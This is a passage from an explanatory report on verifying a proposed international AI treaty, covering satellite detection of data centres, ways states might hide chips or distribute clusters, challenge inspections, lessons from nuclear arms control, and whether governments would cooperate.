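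The best evidence on how small a data centre satellites can find comes from a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. In his tests, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) and missed all four below that size. The sample is small, but there is a good physical reason for the result. A 10-megawatt site needs large cooling towers or chillers but only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them on such a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100s has chillers like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

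These limits depend on how much power a site uses, and the same power supports more computing as chips improve. If performance per watt rises 1.34-fold a year, the rate reported earlier for AI supercomputers, a 10-megawatt site built three years from now could hold the equivalent of 24,000 H100s. The draft would ban research into more efficient chips partly for this reason.

### Sites that someone wants to hide

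All of this evidence comes from sites that nobody was trying to hide. Meta, for example, applies for permits and has no reason to disguise its cooling fans. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that other countries could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government were concealing it, although a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

An existing factory might be the best place to hide a data centre because it already has a large power supply. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned it into a data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest searching declared data centres for hidden rooms and asking suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment where they have delivered it.

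In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underground or disguised industrial sites more likely hiding places than the seabed. They examined a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. One undersea cable could supply that power, and the water would disperse the heat so well that thermal satellites would probably miss it. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, the seabed cluster would have one about every half hour, and many of the repairs need a person to unplug or clean a part. Construction would also be conspicuous, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable, and other countries can track them.

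A government could also spread the chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a state could probably hide one. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. Training one model across all of them would be less efficient, but even a 30 percent higher cost would not deter a government willing to spend billions. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret buildings.

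Someone could go further and use thousands of clusters, each too small for the treaty to cover. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes this as a loophole in the original draft. The draft already banned such a network, but a person caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI's simulations suggest that the new memory limit would nearly double the cost of this method and require five times as many sites. An operation with tens of thousands of sites would need many technicians, any of whom might report it.

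The hardest network to find may be one of a few dozen medium-sized sites. Each site could be too small for satellites to recognise, and the whole network could be small enough for a government to staff with people it trusts. The simulations come from the institute promoting the treaty, and they extrapolate from smaller experiments to networks that nobody has built.

### Challenge inspections

If one country suspected a hidden site in another, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. This would work well against a large site, because 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers, which would be hard to move unnoticed. A cluster of 100 H100s fills only 13 servers, which could leave in one lorry before anyone asked for an inspection.

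The draft allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, about the size needed for 100 H100s. If a country had 1,000 of them and one was violating the treaty, 20 random inspections would have a 2 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors would need good leads from intelligence agencies or whistleblowers. The draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

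A more serious weakness is that each inspection needs the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model here, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. Negotiators could fix the draft by changing one sentence, but the two governments might not want that change.

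### What nuclear inspections suggest

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that governments could verify chip inventories at least well enough to catch very large secret stocks, mainly by using methods that have already worked for nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union's successor states carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

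The International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme while concentrating on particular facilities. Chip inspectors could similarly count every chip at every declared data centre correctly and learn nothing about an undeclared one. In 1997 the agency approved a model agreement that lets its inspectors look for undeclared material, and it has since used intelligence from member states, including on Iran. The draft treaty copies this approach by combining declarations with satellites, interviews and informants.

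Lost or stolen chips are harder to find than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can use radiation detectors, but Scher and Thiergart note that an AI chip has no notable physical attributes and is hard to tell from other computers at a distance.

The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because they were difficult to detect. An AI treaty could similarly cover only clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents at first, then lower the limit as inspectors got better at finding smaller ones. Starting high would make the treaty far easier to verify, but an exempt cluster just below the limit could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day.

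### Whether states would cooperate

If superintelligence could kill everyone, no government gains by building it first, and each has a reason to accept inspections in return for inspecting its rivals. Smaller countries would have a more practical reason to join the treaty, since only members could buy and use AI chips. MIRI argues that it would not need every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, factories and cloud access could restrain those outside it.

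That argument depends on leaders believing in the danger. Scher and colleagues admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they propose building up to one in stages, beginning with voluntary disclosures. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivalry to continue. In their account, states put their own security first and restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give a rival dominance. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post on a similar treaty proposal, argues that such a plan could struggle in China because it rests on a misunderstanding of how a one-party system works.

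The census could discourage countries from declaring all their chips. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that chips in declared sites are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. A general in either country would see the census as a list of targets and might want to keep some chips off it. Each side would expect the other to hide chips for this reason, so 100,000 chips unaccounted for through innocent error could look like proof of cheating. The draft gives an accused country five days to explain itself, which is very little time to trace a batch of servers through several resellers.

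A Chinese company that declared 5,000 smuggled H100s would be handing over their serial numbers, which American prosecutors could use against its suppliers. If Washington wanted a complete count, it would probably have to promise not to use the declarations in export cases, and Congress might find that promise hard to accept.
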